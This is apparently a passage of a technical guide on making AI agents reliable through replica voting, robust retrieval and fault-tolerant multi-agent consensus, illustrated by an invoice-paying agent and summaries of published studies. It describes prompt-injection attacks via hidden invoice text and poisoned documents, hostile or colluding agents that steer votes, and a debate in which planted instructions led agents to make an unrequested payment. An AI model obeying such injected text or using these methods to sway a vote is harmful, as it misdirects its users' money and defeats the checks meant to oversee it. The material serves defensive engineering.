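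Models sold under different brand names may be the same model. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although they knew of no public link between the two. Models trained on the same data can also share a weakness. *ThinkTrap* (2025) tested prompts that make a model produce extremely long outputs. The prompts transferred well between models fine-tuned on the same dataset but poorly between models that shared only a Llama base.

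### Measuring co-failure before paying for replicas

The published rates come mostly from exam questions, so a builder should measure how often the candidate models fail on the same inputs in the agent's own task. This only requires running each model on a sample of past inputs.

1. Draw a random sample of inputs with known right answers, such as invoices whose payments the suppliers have confirmed. Kohli's correlation estimate settled after about 200 items, but rare joint failures need a larger sample. If *n* inputs produce no joint failure, the true rate could still be about 3/*n*, so 300 clean invoices only rule out rates above 1%.
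2. Run every candidate with the prompt and connection that the agent will use. Ask for the value itself, not a choice from a list. Run the best candidate three times as a comparison.
3. Have code compare each action field with the right answer. Inspect by hand every input on which all candidates fail, because the recorded answer may be wrong or the input may lack the necessary information.
4. Count joint failures and matching wrong answers for each possible pool.
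5. Choose a pool using half of the sample and check it on the other half. The best of many pools may simply have been lucky.

Suppose a test of three readers on 1,000 invoices gives these invented results:

| Outcome | Invoices |
|---|---|
| Best single reader is wrong | 12 |
| All three readers are wrong | 5 |
| At least two return the same wrong value | 9 |
| All three return the same wrong value | 4 |
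| The three do not all agree | 40 |

A perfect selector would fix at most 7 of the best reader's 12 mistakes, leaving at least 5. A majority vote would reduce wrong payments from 12 to 9. Requiring all three to agree would reduce them to 4, but the agent would hold 40 invoices for a person to check.

Five joint failures are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% range for the true rate is about 0.2% to 1.2%. Chen recommends using the lower end to calculate the largest plausible gain. Subtracting 0.2% from the best reader's 1.2% error rate gives 1.0%, or ten mistakes avoided per 1,000 invoices, ignoring the uncertainty in the best reader's rate. If avoiding those mistakes is worth less than the extra calls cost, no vote or selector using these models can pay for itself. This calculation doesn't measure the value of stopping when the readers disagree, which depends on how often they return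 the same wrong value.

A builder who doesn't know the correct answers can still find some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues pair each claim with its opposite, such as "the total is above €10,000" and "the total is €10,000 or less". One of the two must be false, so if two models accept both claims, they have shared a mistake. With the models' bias towards answering yes removed, this check caught 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models' text outputs accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, so a low count doesn't show that shared errors are rare.

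Attacks need a separate test because results on ordinary invoices don't measure how the models respond to them. The builder can plant hostile texts in copies of the sample invoices, including texts developed against the strongest candidate model, and count how many models return the attacker's account number for each text. The share of texts that fool two or more models shows how often an attacker could win the vote.

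## Comparing outputs and deciding the vote

Before code can count votes, it needs a rule for when two outputs are the same. One invoice reader may return "€14,800.00" and another "14800 EUR", which a byte-for-byte comparison treats as a disagreement. An overly strict rule stops the agent when nothing is wrong, while an overly loose one may let the voter count a hostile answer together with honest ones.

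### Making outputs comparable

The most reliable method is to put small structured fields in a standard form with code, then compare only those fields. For the invoice readers, code can convert amounts to whole cents and remove spaces from account numbers. The comparison excludes the readers' explanations.

The builder then has to choose between voting on each field and voting on the whole record. If each of three readers gets a different field wrong, voting on each field recovers the correct invoice, but voting on whole records fails because no two match. However, voting on each field can combine values that don't belong together. Suppose an email contains two invoices, and one honest reader returns the first while another returns the second. A hostile third reader can return the first invoice's supplier and amount with the second invoice's account number, and it will win all three fields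 by two votes to one. In a vote on whole records, no two would match and the payment would stop.

Wrong replicas are more likely to agree when a field has few possible values. *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces* (McAllister, Sun and Vouk, 1987) addresses this problem by separating agreement from correctness. If only two answers are possible, any two wrong replicas agree. If three replicas are each wrong 10% of the time, independently, a wrong majority forms on a yes-or-no question in 2.8% of cases. If the wrong answers are instead spread evenly over 100 values, a wrong majority forms in only 0.03% of cases. In about 2.8% of cases no two answers match, so the agent can stop. Replicas of the invoice matcher should therefore return the figures they compared as well as a verdict.

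Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so the orchestrator can run candidate programs on the same inputs and group those whose outputs all match. This separates two programs only if at least one input makes their outputs differ. For example, grouping by the public tests in Luo and colleagues' router experiments would have put many insecure altered programs with the unaltered ones.

For free text, the remaining option is to ask a model whether two outputs mean the same thing.

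### A comparer can go bad too

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) compares answers using a small language model that labels whether one statement contradicts another. The model labels about 91% of pairs correctly in an ordinary test, but only 70% in a deliberately hard one. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so a 9% error rate would mean about four wrong labels per vote.

The damage a bad extra call can do depends on how many votes it handles. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026), a separate call extracts each agent's final answer from its last message, under instructions not to change the text. One bad extraction spoils one vote, while a bad comparer that judges every pair can spoil the whole count. A *merger*, a call that reads all the outputs and writes a combined answer, can return an answer that differs from the majority's. It is also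 exposed to any injected text that the outputs repeat.

arc42's *N-Version Redundancy*, an engineering reference page, warns that a faulty voter corrupts every decision and says that it must therefore stay simple and have its own verification. If a builder needs a model as comparer, the orchestrator can show it two short texts at a time, accept only "same" or "different", and treat any other output as "different". A wrong "different" can only delay the agent when the voter fails closed, while a wrong "same" can lead to a wrong payment.

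### Correct versions that disagree near a threshold

Numbers are easier to compare than text, but *The Consistent Comparison Problem in N-Version Software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that correct programs can disagree when their results depend on a threshold.

Suppose the invoice agent sends payments above €20,000 to a person, and three replicas convert a dollar invoice to euros. Because they round at different points, two get €19,999.99 and the third gets €20,000.01. Although all three conversions are good enough, two replicas pay and the third refers the invoice to a person. The two that pay still form a majority, but *Design Methods, Programming Techniques, and Issues*, a textbook chapter on fault-tolerant software, explains that a second threshold can split them. The voter then has three different outputs, all acceptable, and no majority, so a system of correct versions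 can fail where a single version would have worked.

Rounding doesn't solve this. If the replicas round to the nearest hundred, €14,849.99 becomes €14,800 and €14,850.01 becomes €14,900. Brilliant and colleagues proved that no other rule works either, if each replica has to apply it alone. Such a rule would have to give any two neighbouring numbers the same result, so 1 would match 2, 2 would match 3, and so on, until every number had the same result and the comparison was useless. Adding a tolerance to the threshold only moves the problem to the edge of the tolerance.

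The replicas could instead agree on the number before comparing it with the threshold. The textbook chapter calls this impractical for N-version programs, which would have to exchange intermediate values. An orchestrator can do it easily by taking the median of the converted amounts the replicas return, and code then applies the €20,000 limit once. The same approach works if replicas of the matcher score how well the goods match the order. The orchestrator should combine the scores before comparing the result with the threshold.

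Brilliant and colleagues proposed *confidence signals*, in which a version flags its own output if a number was very close to a threshold, and the voter ignores flagged outputs. This is risky if one replica is hostile, because it won't flag itself and will be the only one left if both honest replicas flag their outputs. A voter that still requires two matching unflagged outputs would stop instead of accepting the hostile one.

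Disagreements can also outlast their cause if each version keeps its own records. In one example from the textbook chapter, a version decides that a sensor has failed and stops using it, while the others keep using it. The versions may never agree again, and the only practical response is to switch to a backup or a safe state. An agent can avoid this if the orchestrator keeps one shared record and sends it with every call.

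### One hostile replica under four voting rules

Once the outputs are comparable, the voter needs a rule for picking one. In the table, a trusted voter compares three replicas, one of which is hostile and can base its output on what the others return. Under the last rule, the voter repeatedly calls the replicas in turn until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, where *k* is at least 2.

| Rule | Both honest replicas are right | One honest replica is wrong |
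|---|---|---|
| Majority | The right answer wins | The hostile replica can make the wrong answer win, or block the vote |
| Unanimity | The hostile replica can block the vote | It can block the vote but cannot make a wrong answer win |
| Median | The right answer wins | The hostile replica can pick any value between the right and the wrong one |
| First to lead by *k* | The right answer wins | The wrong answer wins if the honest replica keeps repeating its mistake |

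Unanimity is the safest rule for payments, but a single hostile replica can block every payment. The median always produces a result, even when the replicas disagree. If two honest replicas return €14,800 and €41,800, a hostile third can set the median to any amount between them, and the payment still goes through. Builders who use the median should also require the values to be close together.

To save calls, *EMS* (2026) takes a majority vote one model at a time and stops once the result is settled.

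Lead-by-*k* voting has no fixed number of draws, so a close race can take many. If an attacker controls a random half of the draws and always gives the same wrong answer, the race takes *k*² draws on average, or 100 when *k* is 10. The builder should set a maximum number of draws and fail closed when the vote reaches it.

### Why a lead of *k* is so effective against chance errors

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied lead-by-*k* voting to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg for intermediate moves. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In an earlier study, leading models that wrote out all the moves in one output usually succeeded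 with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as the number of disks increased.

Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, splits the task into single moves.

1. Each call receives the rules, a fixed strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns the next move and the resulting position.
2. The orchestrator discards any output that is too long or in the wrong format, without trying to repair it.
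3. It draws more outputs until one answer, meaning a move and a position together, leads every other answer by *k* votes. The winning position goes into the next call.

Suppose each draw is right with probability *p*, independently, and all wrong draws give the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. If the right answer wins after *w* wrong draws, there were *w* + *k* right ones. Any such sequence has probability *p*<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*</sup>. Swapping right and wrong in every draw gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability *p*<sup>*w*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*w*+*k*</sup>. The first probability is (*p*/(1 − *p*))<sup>*k*</sup> times the second, whatever *w* is. Right and wrong results therefore occur in the ratio *p*<sup>*k*</sup> to (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so:

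> P(right answer wins the step) = *p*<sup>*k*</sup> / (*p*<sup>*k*</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)<sup>*k*</sup>)

The chance of completing the whole task is this probability raised to the power of the number of steps. The table shows the results when each draw is right 99% of the time.

| *k* | Chance of a wrong step | All 1,048,575 steps right | Average draws per step |
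|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 0% | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% | 4.08 |

Raising *k*, the required lead in votes, from 3 to 4 takes a third more model calls and makes a run that would probably fail almost certain to succeed. Each further increase of one vote makes wrong steps about 99 times rarer, so the necessary *k* grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

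This works only if each call does very little. When a call makes many moves, one mistake makes its whole output wrong, so matching outputs become rare. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with *p* = 0.99 and *k* unchanged, making 100 moves per call multiplies the total cost by 2.7, and making 1,000 multiplies it by about 23,000.

### The million-step run

Meyerson and colleagues first estimated each model's error rate on a sample of steps. They chose the small model GPT-4.1-mini because it had the lowest projected cost among the commercial models. They calculated that *k* = 3 was enough for a 95% chance of success, which implies an error rate of at most about 0.37% per draw. In the full run, all 1,048,575 moves were right. The vast majority of steps needed only the first three votes.

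The orchestrator discarded outputs longer than 750 tokens. The error rate was around 1 in 1,000 for short outputs and about 1 in 10 for those above roughly 700 tokens. Long outputs were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding long and malformed outputs reduced the number of steps on which the first two draws were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such steps, but there were many more when code repaired malformed outputs and accepted long ones.

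Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The position lists each peg's disks from bottom to top, and one list began with disk 14 and ended with disk 2. In the two wrong outputs that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model mistook disk 14 for the top disk and moved disk 13 to that peg. These outputs agree on the move but write the new position differently, so MAKER counted them as two separate answers. If MAKER had compared only the moves, it would have added the wrong votes together, and the right answer might have lost. A few lines of code that check whether a larger disk rests on a smaller one would have rejected both outputs without a vote.

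### Less regular tasks

Towers of Hanoi suits voting unusually well because the prompt contains the strategy, each step has exactly one right answer, and the steps are all much alike. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle.

The formula also requires the right answer to be the most likely one at every step, not just on average. Suppose one of the million steps has *p* = 0.6 instead of 0.99. With *k* = 4, the right answer wins that step 84% of the time, which lowers the chance of a perfect run from 99% to 83%. If *p* is below 0.5, as it would be for an invoice layout that most calls misread, a larger *k* makes the right answer less likely to win. At *p* = 0.4, it wins 23% of the time with *k* = 3 and only 2% with *k* = 10.

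Later studies suggest which errors voting can remove. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) had models write out the first moves for ten disks with shuffled labels. The decline in accuracy on longer sequences was consistent with a build-up of small random errors, which voting handles well, rather than a breakdown in reasoning. *LEAD* (2026) compared Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two sets of pieces swap sides. Most of o4-mini's errors in Hanoi were wrong choices of move, while most in Checkers Jumping were mistakes in updating the position after choosing a move. *LEAD* notes that Hanoi's numbered disks make updates much easier. In many agents, code can carry out the chosen action and record the new state, so the model doesn't have to.

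Meyerson and colleagues also tried multiplication without a fixed list of steps. Some calls proposed ways to split a problem, and others voted on the proposals. With a large enough *k*, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory that predicts splitting a task and cross-checking the parts will bring errors close to zero, and it reports the same pattern in MAKER. But it calls the match structural, because MAKER relies on repeated random draws. All these tasks have exact answers, so they provide little evidence about work such as negotiating a contract, where two good outputs may have no step in common.

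### When an attacker controls the draws

The formula assumes that errors are random and independent. If a hidden notice in an invoice fools the reader on every draw, the attacker's account number wins unanimously, with a lead of *k* after *k* draws. This happens for any value of *k*, and the result looks as decisive as possible.

If an injection works only some of the time, voting moves its success rate closer to 0% or 100%. The table assumes that draws are independent and that all draws in which the injection fails give the same correct answer.

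| Injection works on | *k* = 1 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of draws | 30% | 7% | 0.02% |
| 60% of draws | 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 100% of draws | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An attacker who can test different texts will look for one that works more than half the time. If they find one, extra draws help them.

### One document per call

All of these draws have the same hostile text in their input. A program can instead give each call a different document, so that a hostile document reaches only one of them. This is possible in *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a program fetches documents related to a question and a model answers from them. In an ordinary RAG system, one call reads all the documents, and a single poisoned one can decide the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, which answers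 the question from each document separately and then combines the answers.

This design gives a guarantee that holds whatever the poisoned documents contain. Suppose a multiple-choice question has ten documents, two of them poisoned, and the votes from the other eight split 6–2. The attacker can add at most two votes for the second-placed answer, making it 6–4, so the winner doesn't change. If the clean votes split 5–3, the attacker can force a tie. In general, the winner is safe if its lead among the clean votes is greater than the number of poisoned documents.

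Free-text answers need another method, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" don't match. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, counts each word once per answer, and drops the rare ones. With ten usable answers and the settings for short questions, a keyword has to appear in at least two answers. The model then writes the final answer from the remaining keywords, without seeing the documents. One poisoned document cannot get "Fuji" onto the list if no other answer mentions it. The last call still merges the answers, but hostile instructions are unlikely to reach it. It can still fail in other ways, for example if a router alters its output.

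To prove a guarantee for a test question, Xiang and colleagues work out which keywords the attacker could push over the limit. They run the final call on every possible combination and record the worst result. A second version of RobustRAG adds up the probabilities that the separate calls give to each possible next word. If no word has a clear lead, it can use the word the model would choose without any documents.

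On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, the keyword version of RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered 71% of questions correctly when there was no attack. For 38% of questions, the answer was guaranteed to be correct even if an attacker poisoned one document in ten with any content they chose. In actual attacks across several tests, the attacker's answer appeared at most 15% of the time, compared with up to 100% without the defence. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, rather than ten times as long, because each call read only one document.

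The 38% is a test result. A builder cannot run the same check on a live question, because the proof requires clean documents and the correct answer. The guarantee no longer holds when half of the documents are poisoned. Separate calls also cannot easily answer a question that needs facts from several documents.

### Filtering documents by majority

Shen and colleagues keep the separate answers but use them only to choose documents. Their comparer marks which answers contradict each other, and code finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict. If two sets are the same size, the code picks the one with higher-ranked documents. A final call then reads those documents together. The table shows their results with GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, one of which contained an injection in the attacked runs. The news column gives the percentage of correct answers, and the biography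 column gives a quality score out of 100.

| System | News: no attack | News: top document poisoned | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: last document poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77 | 49 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71 | 68 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

The advantage is largest for long texts, where keywords lose much of the content. But the guarantee is weaker because it depends on the comparer. Shen and colleagues prove that a poisoned document is increasingly unlikely to get through as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are poisoned and the comparer's error rates are low enough. With eight honest documents and two poisoned ones, the comparer would have to wrongly report a contradiction between two honest answers less than 6.25% of the time. Its benchmark error rate is about 9%. That benchmark uses different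 texts and also counts other kinds of error, so the rate of false contradictions may be lower, but the published figures don't show that it is below 6.25%.

The two groups also disagree about whether to use search rankings. Shen and colleagues use them because it is difficult to get a false page to the top of the results, while Xiang and colleagues ignore them because attackers can manipulate them.

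*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) avoids generating separate answers. It represents the meaning of each small group of documents as a point in space, then picks a group at the centre of the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the points. If more than half of the groups are clean, there is a proven limit on how far poisoned documents can move this centre. When two of ten documents are poisoned, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are clean, but only 56 of the 120 possible groups of three are. The method therefore tolerates two poisoned documents with pairs but only one with groups of three. On one benchmark with 20% of the documents poisoned, accuracy was 71% and attacks succeeded 1% of the time.

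Tan and colleagues designed the method mainly to counter false information, not prompt injection. A limit on changes in meaning is also a poor safeguard for payments, since two invoices that differ only in the account number have nearly the same meaning. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also removes documents that differ from the majority, based on how each one changes the internal state of a separate model. The paper reports low attack success even against attackers who know the whole method.

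The invoice agent often has only one document that gives the account number, so no other document can outvote it. Isolation becomes useful if the company also has the supplier's contract and earlier invoices. Separate calls can read the account number from each document, and the orchestrator can hold the payment if the number on the new invoice differs from the rest. The orchestrator should count one vote per source, not per document, because an attacker could email many false invoices.

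## Groups of models that must agree among themselves

If three readers vote with separate answers, one bad reader controls only one vote. If they see one another's outputs before giving their final answers, a reader that mistook €14,800 for €41,800 might check the invoice again and correct itself. But a bad reader can also argue for its own answer and persuade good readers to vote for it.

Suppose one of three readers is bad, the other two start with the right answer, and the bad reader persuades each of them independently with probability *q*. The wrong answer wins a majority if at least one of them gives in, which has probability 1 − (1 − *q*)². If *q* is 10%, the wrong answer wins 19% of the time, whereas a vote on the readers' first answers would always be right.

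### What discussion adds when nobody is lying

In *multi-agent debate*, the usual form of discussion, several models answer the same question, then read each other's answers and reasons and revise their own answers over one or more rounds. A vote or another model then picks the result.

When debate improves models' answers, part of the gain may come from the chance to revise rather than from the discussion. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with models that revised their answers alone. Both methods did much better than answering once. On a hard set of exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7% revising alone and 60.7% in debate, which also used far more tokens. On a set of maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 41.0% alone and 39.3% in debate, a difference that could be due to chance.

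Debate can also hide mistakes by removing disagreement. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra (2026) tested three open-weight models and found that debate was slightly more accurate than a majority vote on their first answers. But debate produced unanimous wrong answers 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than when the models revised their answers separately. An agent that holds a payment only when its readers disagree would miss these errors.

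*SLMJury* (2026) describes how debate can remove the disagreement that would warn of an error. Three copies of Qwen3-4B judged answers and debated only if they disagreed at first. In 35–40% of those debates, a correct copy switched to a wrong judgment in response to wrong arguments. If the other two copies were both wrong, a majority vote would have failed even without debate, but a rule requiring all three to agree would have stopped the agent. Debate lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.8% for one copy alone to 87.0%. The best mixed group, in which Qwen3-4B debated two weaker models, scored 84.5%.

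### Agreeing on any number at all

Models may fail to agree even when no answer is better than another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sent all the others a proposal with a reason and voted on whether to stop. The run ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all honest agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers.

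With no faulty agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B succeeded in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, compared with 33.3% for groups of 16. Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4% when the prompt didn't mention that malicious agents might be present, and it needed half as many rounds.

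Most of the failures were liveness failures, in which the agents ran out of rounds without agreeing. When the researchers added one to four malicious agents to eight honest ones, success fell sharply, but most failures were still of this kind. These groups seldom settled on an invalid number, which would have been a safety failure.

The experiment used two fairly small models from one family and a single attack strategy, so newer models may do much better. Still, it shows that reaching agreement is a poor job to give to models. If no agent is faulty, ordinary code can solve the task in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

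### Dropping the highest and lowest proposals

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* gave part of the work back to code. Before each model saw the group's proposals, a filter sorted them and removed the *f* lowest and the *f* highest. Suppose seven agents include two attackers, so *f* is 2, and the proposals are:

> 2, 18, 21, 22, 24, 25, 48

The attackers proposed 2 and 48. The filter removes the two lowest proposals, 2 and 18, and the two highest, 25 and 48, leaving 21, 22 and 24. This also discards two honest proposals, but the filter works without identifying which ones are honest.

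Any number that survives the filter lies within the range of the honest proposals. The filter has removed two numbers at or below the survivor, and at most two of these three numbers, counting the survivor, can come from attackers, so at least one honest proposal is no higher than the survivor. By the same reasoning, at least one is no lower.

In the tests, 15 honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The table gives the share of runs in which they succeeded, and each figure comes from only ten runs. Temperature controls how random a model's outputs are.

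| Temperature | Two attackers: no filter | Two attackers: filter | Four attackers: no filter | Four attackers: filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 80% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 90% |

Altogether, the agents agreed in 59 of 60 runs with the filter and 17 of 60 without it. The builder doesn't need to know the exact number of attackers. With *f* set to 6, every run succeeded whether there were zero, two or four attackers.

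The attackers in these tests were easy to filter out because they didn't know about the filter and were told to push the group towards 0 or 50, the values the filter removes. In the example above, two attackers who both propose 25 leave the honest agents with 22, 24 and 25. All three are in the honest range, but the attackers have pulled the group upward and can pull it elsewhere in the next round. The paper acknowledges that such an attacker could evade the filter.

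The filter also kept working with more than seven attackers, the most the classical 3*f* + 1 bound allows here. This is consistent with the bound, which implies only that every method is vulnerable to some attack when there are more attackers than that.

Like the median, the filter works for amounts but not for account numbers. If the builder already has a trusted orchestrator, the orchestrator can skip the discussion and take the median of the first proposals, which is what remains after trimming as many values as possible from both ends.

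### One deceptive member in a mixture

Most groups of models exchange text, which is much harder to filter. In a *mixture of agents*, models work in layers, and each layer reads the previous layer's answers. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested mixtures with three models in the first layer, three in the second, and an *aggregator* model that writes the final answer. They told one model to mislead the others.

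AlpacaEval 2.0 scores a model on 805 general questions by the share of its answers that a judge prefers to those of an older GPT-4 model, corrected for length. Llama 3.1 70B scored 38.1% alone and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest mixture. With one deceptive member in the second layer, the mixture scored 37.9%, so using seven models gave no benefit over using Llama alone.

The damage was greater in a reading test with 500 hard multiple-choice questions. Each member except the aggregator saw a different part of a long text, so the members had to combine their information. The mixture answered 92.8% of the questions correctly when all members were honest, and 44.3% when one second-layer member argued for a wrong answer. The aggregator alone, without the text, scored 37.9%.

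Both figures come from a somewhat artificial setup in which the honest members already knew the right answer and only had to argue for it, which raises the honest score. The fall to 44.3% was also the worst case Wolf and colleagues found. When every member could read the whole text and Llama 3.1 70B was the aggregator, one deceptive member lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. In both tests, the deceiver was one of seven models but wrote one of the three answers the aggregator read.

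False arguments did more harm than missing information. Removing the deceptive member raised accuracy by 15 to 45 points in four tests, even though the group also lost that member's part of the text. A larger aggregator gave some protection in the reading test but none on AlpacaEval.

Wolf and colleagues tried four defences against the worst case in the reading test. None of them needs to know which member is deceptive.

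| Defence | How it works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | The aggregator reads all three answers | 44% |
| Group and label | Code sorts the answers into two groups by meaning and tells the aggregator which is which | 55% |
| Subsets and vote | The aggregator answers once for each subset of the three answers, and the majority wins | 61% |
| Subsets and group | The same, but code groups the results by meaning and the aggregator reads only the larger group | 80% |
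| Group and filter | Code groups the three answers by meaning and drops the smaller group | 82% |

The vote over subsets probably did poorly because three answers have seven non-empty subsets, and the deceptive answer is in four of them. Dropping the smaller group was the most accurate defence and used among the least compute. On AlpacaEval, it restored the score to 50.2%. But it assumes the deceiver is in the minority. If two of the three answers came from colluding members, the same code would drop the honest one.

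### A debate that ended in a payment

Later work suggests that stronger models are harder to mislead. In *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), five models debated for one round, then a coordinating model read their answers and decided. Three of the five colluded on the same wrong answer. With GPT-4o in every role, the collusion changed a right answer to a wrong one in 28.3% of tasks. The rate was 6.9% with GPT-5 and 3.3% with GPT-6 Astra, although the GPT-6 Astra figure appears to come from only two tasks.

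A simple vote count would have done worse because the colluders were a majority, whereas the coordinating model could compare the evidence each member gave. During the debate, at most 3.3% of the honest agents that began with the right answer switched to a wrong one. But the design depends heavily on the coordinator, and the attack succeeded every time when the attacker controlled the coordinator.

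Debate was much less safe when the models could take actions. In simulated office work, planted instructions generally had more effect on the group than on a single agent. In one task, which resembles the invoice agent's job, the user asked only for a change of address, but a shared file contained hostile text instructing the agents to read a bill, and the bill contained an instruction to pay. A single agent read the bill and changed only the address. In the group, two of the five agents at first recommended paying, so a majority vote at that point would have blocked the payment. After the debate, all five recommended paying, and the coordinating model sent 98.70 to the payee.

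### CP-WBFT: following the most confident member

Three designs aim to limit the influence of bad members in groups of models that exchange text. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CP-WBFT, which gives more weight to confident answers.

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score from 0 to 1.
2. If another agent that it can hear has a higher score, it adopts that agent's answer.
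3. The answer with the highest average confidence wins. If there is a tie, the one with more supporters wins.

The score is either the agent's own stated confidence or an estimate that a small classifier makes from the model's internal activity. The researchers trained the classifier on answers they had already marked right or wrong. Both methods assume that confidence is a good guide to correctness and that nobody falsifies the score.

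Zheng and colleagues report success with six faulty agents out of seven (85.7%), whereas the classical bound allows only two. When every agent received messages from all the others, the version with the classifier raised the share of agents with the right answer from 14.3% to 100% on school maths problems and a test of how models handle questions that sound dangerous.

The result is possible because the "faulty" agents followed the procedure and made honest mistakes, so they were not Byzantine. They ran Llama 3 8B, a weaker model than the good agent's Llama 3.1 8B, and the researchers chose the ten questions per task to separate the two models. The starting figure of 14.3% is one in seven, which fits one good agent that was always right and six faulty ones that were always wrong. The classifier, which judged 84% to 95% of answers correctly in separate tests, then only had to give the good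 agent the highest score.

That makes the classifier an acceptance test. If a reliable test can identify the right answer, one correct copy is enough, no matter how many others are wrong. The classical bound applies to groups that have no such test and whose faulty members may behave in any way, including reporting false confidence levels.

The version with stated confidence did less well. Its GPT-4o-mini agent and six "faulty" GPT-3.5 Turbo agents went from 70% to 90% on maths, but only from 25.7% to 30.0% on the safety questions. The starting figure of 70% means the "faulty" agents correctly answered about two thirds or more of the maths problems.

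An attacker can defeat stated confidence by always reporting 1.0. The classifier is harder to fool, but someone trustworthy has to run it with access to every model's internal activity, which builders don't have when they use closed models through a provider.

### DecentLLMs: scoring answers with a geometric median

Jo and Park's system, DecentLLMs, separates the models that answer from the models that judge.

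1. Several *workers* answer the question without seeing one another's answers. They sign their answers and send them to the evaluators.
2. Each *evaluator*, also a model, gives every answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and sound logic.
3. The evaluators exchange their scores using a protocol that ensures they all receive the same ones.
4. For each answer, code combines the evaluators' scores by taking their *geometric median*. If each evaluator's five scores are a point in space, this is the point with the smallest total distance to all the others.
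5. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

With a single score per evaluator, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Suppose three honest evaluators and two hostile ones score two answers out of 100:

| Answer | Honest scores | Hostile scores | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 82, 85, 88 | 0, 0 | 51 | 82 |
| Attacker's | 20, 25, 30 | 100, 100 | 55 | 30 |

The attacker's answer wins if the judges' scores are averaged, but not if the median is used. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, shows more generally that one corrupted judge can bias ordinary polling without limit.

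DecentLLMs assumes that most workers and most evaluators are honest, that signatures are secure, and that messages arrive within a known time. It also needs the honest evaluators to recognise a good answer, which no voting rule can ensure.

On 100 exam questions, the system chose the right answer 71% of the time. Jo and Park compare this with 64% and 50% for two designs in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. They estimated those two figures without running the designs, by assuming that the leader's answer would rank about a third or halfway down the list and checking whether the answer in that position was right. The evaluators, which included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also much stronger than the small open models used as workers. Jo and Park don't report how well an evaluator would have done by answering the questions itself.

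The test in which seven hostile evaluators defeated eight honest ones used a single question. The right answer won when six or fewer evaluators were hostile. The hostile worker's answer contained advertisements and altered numbers, so it was easy to mark down. A plausible answer with one wrong account number would be a harder test.

In this design, the workers never read each other's answers, so a bad answer cannot influence the other workers. It could still influence the evaluators, which read everything.

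### Self-Anchored Consensus: ignoring what others say about themselves

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026, presented at ICML) proposes Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent judges the others' answers itself.

1. Each agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It sends the answer to its neighbours, the agents it can communicate with.
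3. It scores each answer it receives, ignoring any confidence that the sender claims.
4. Among the answers it scored below its own, it drops the lowest, up to a limit of *F*.
5. It reads the remaining answers with their scores and either revises its own answer or keeps it. Steps 2 to 5 then repeat.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its six neighbours' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If *F* is 3, the agent drops the three lowest-scoring answers and reads its neighbours' other three.

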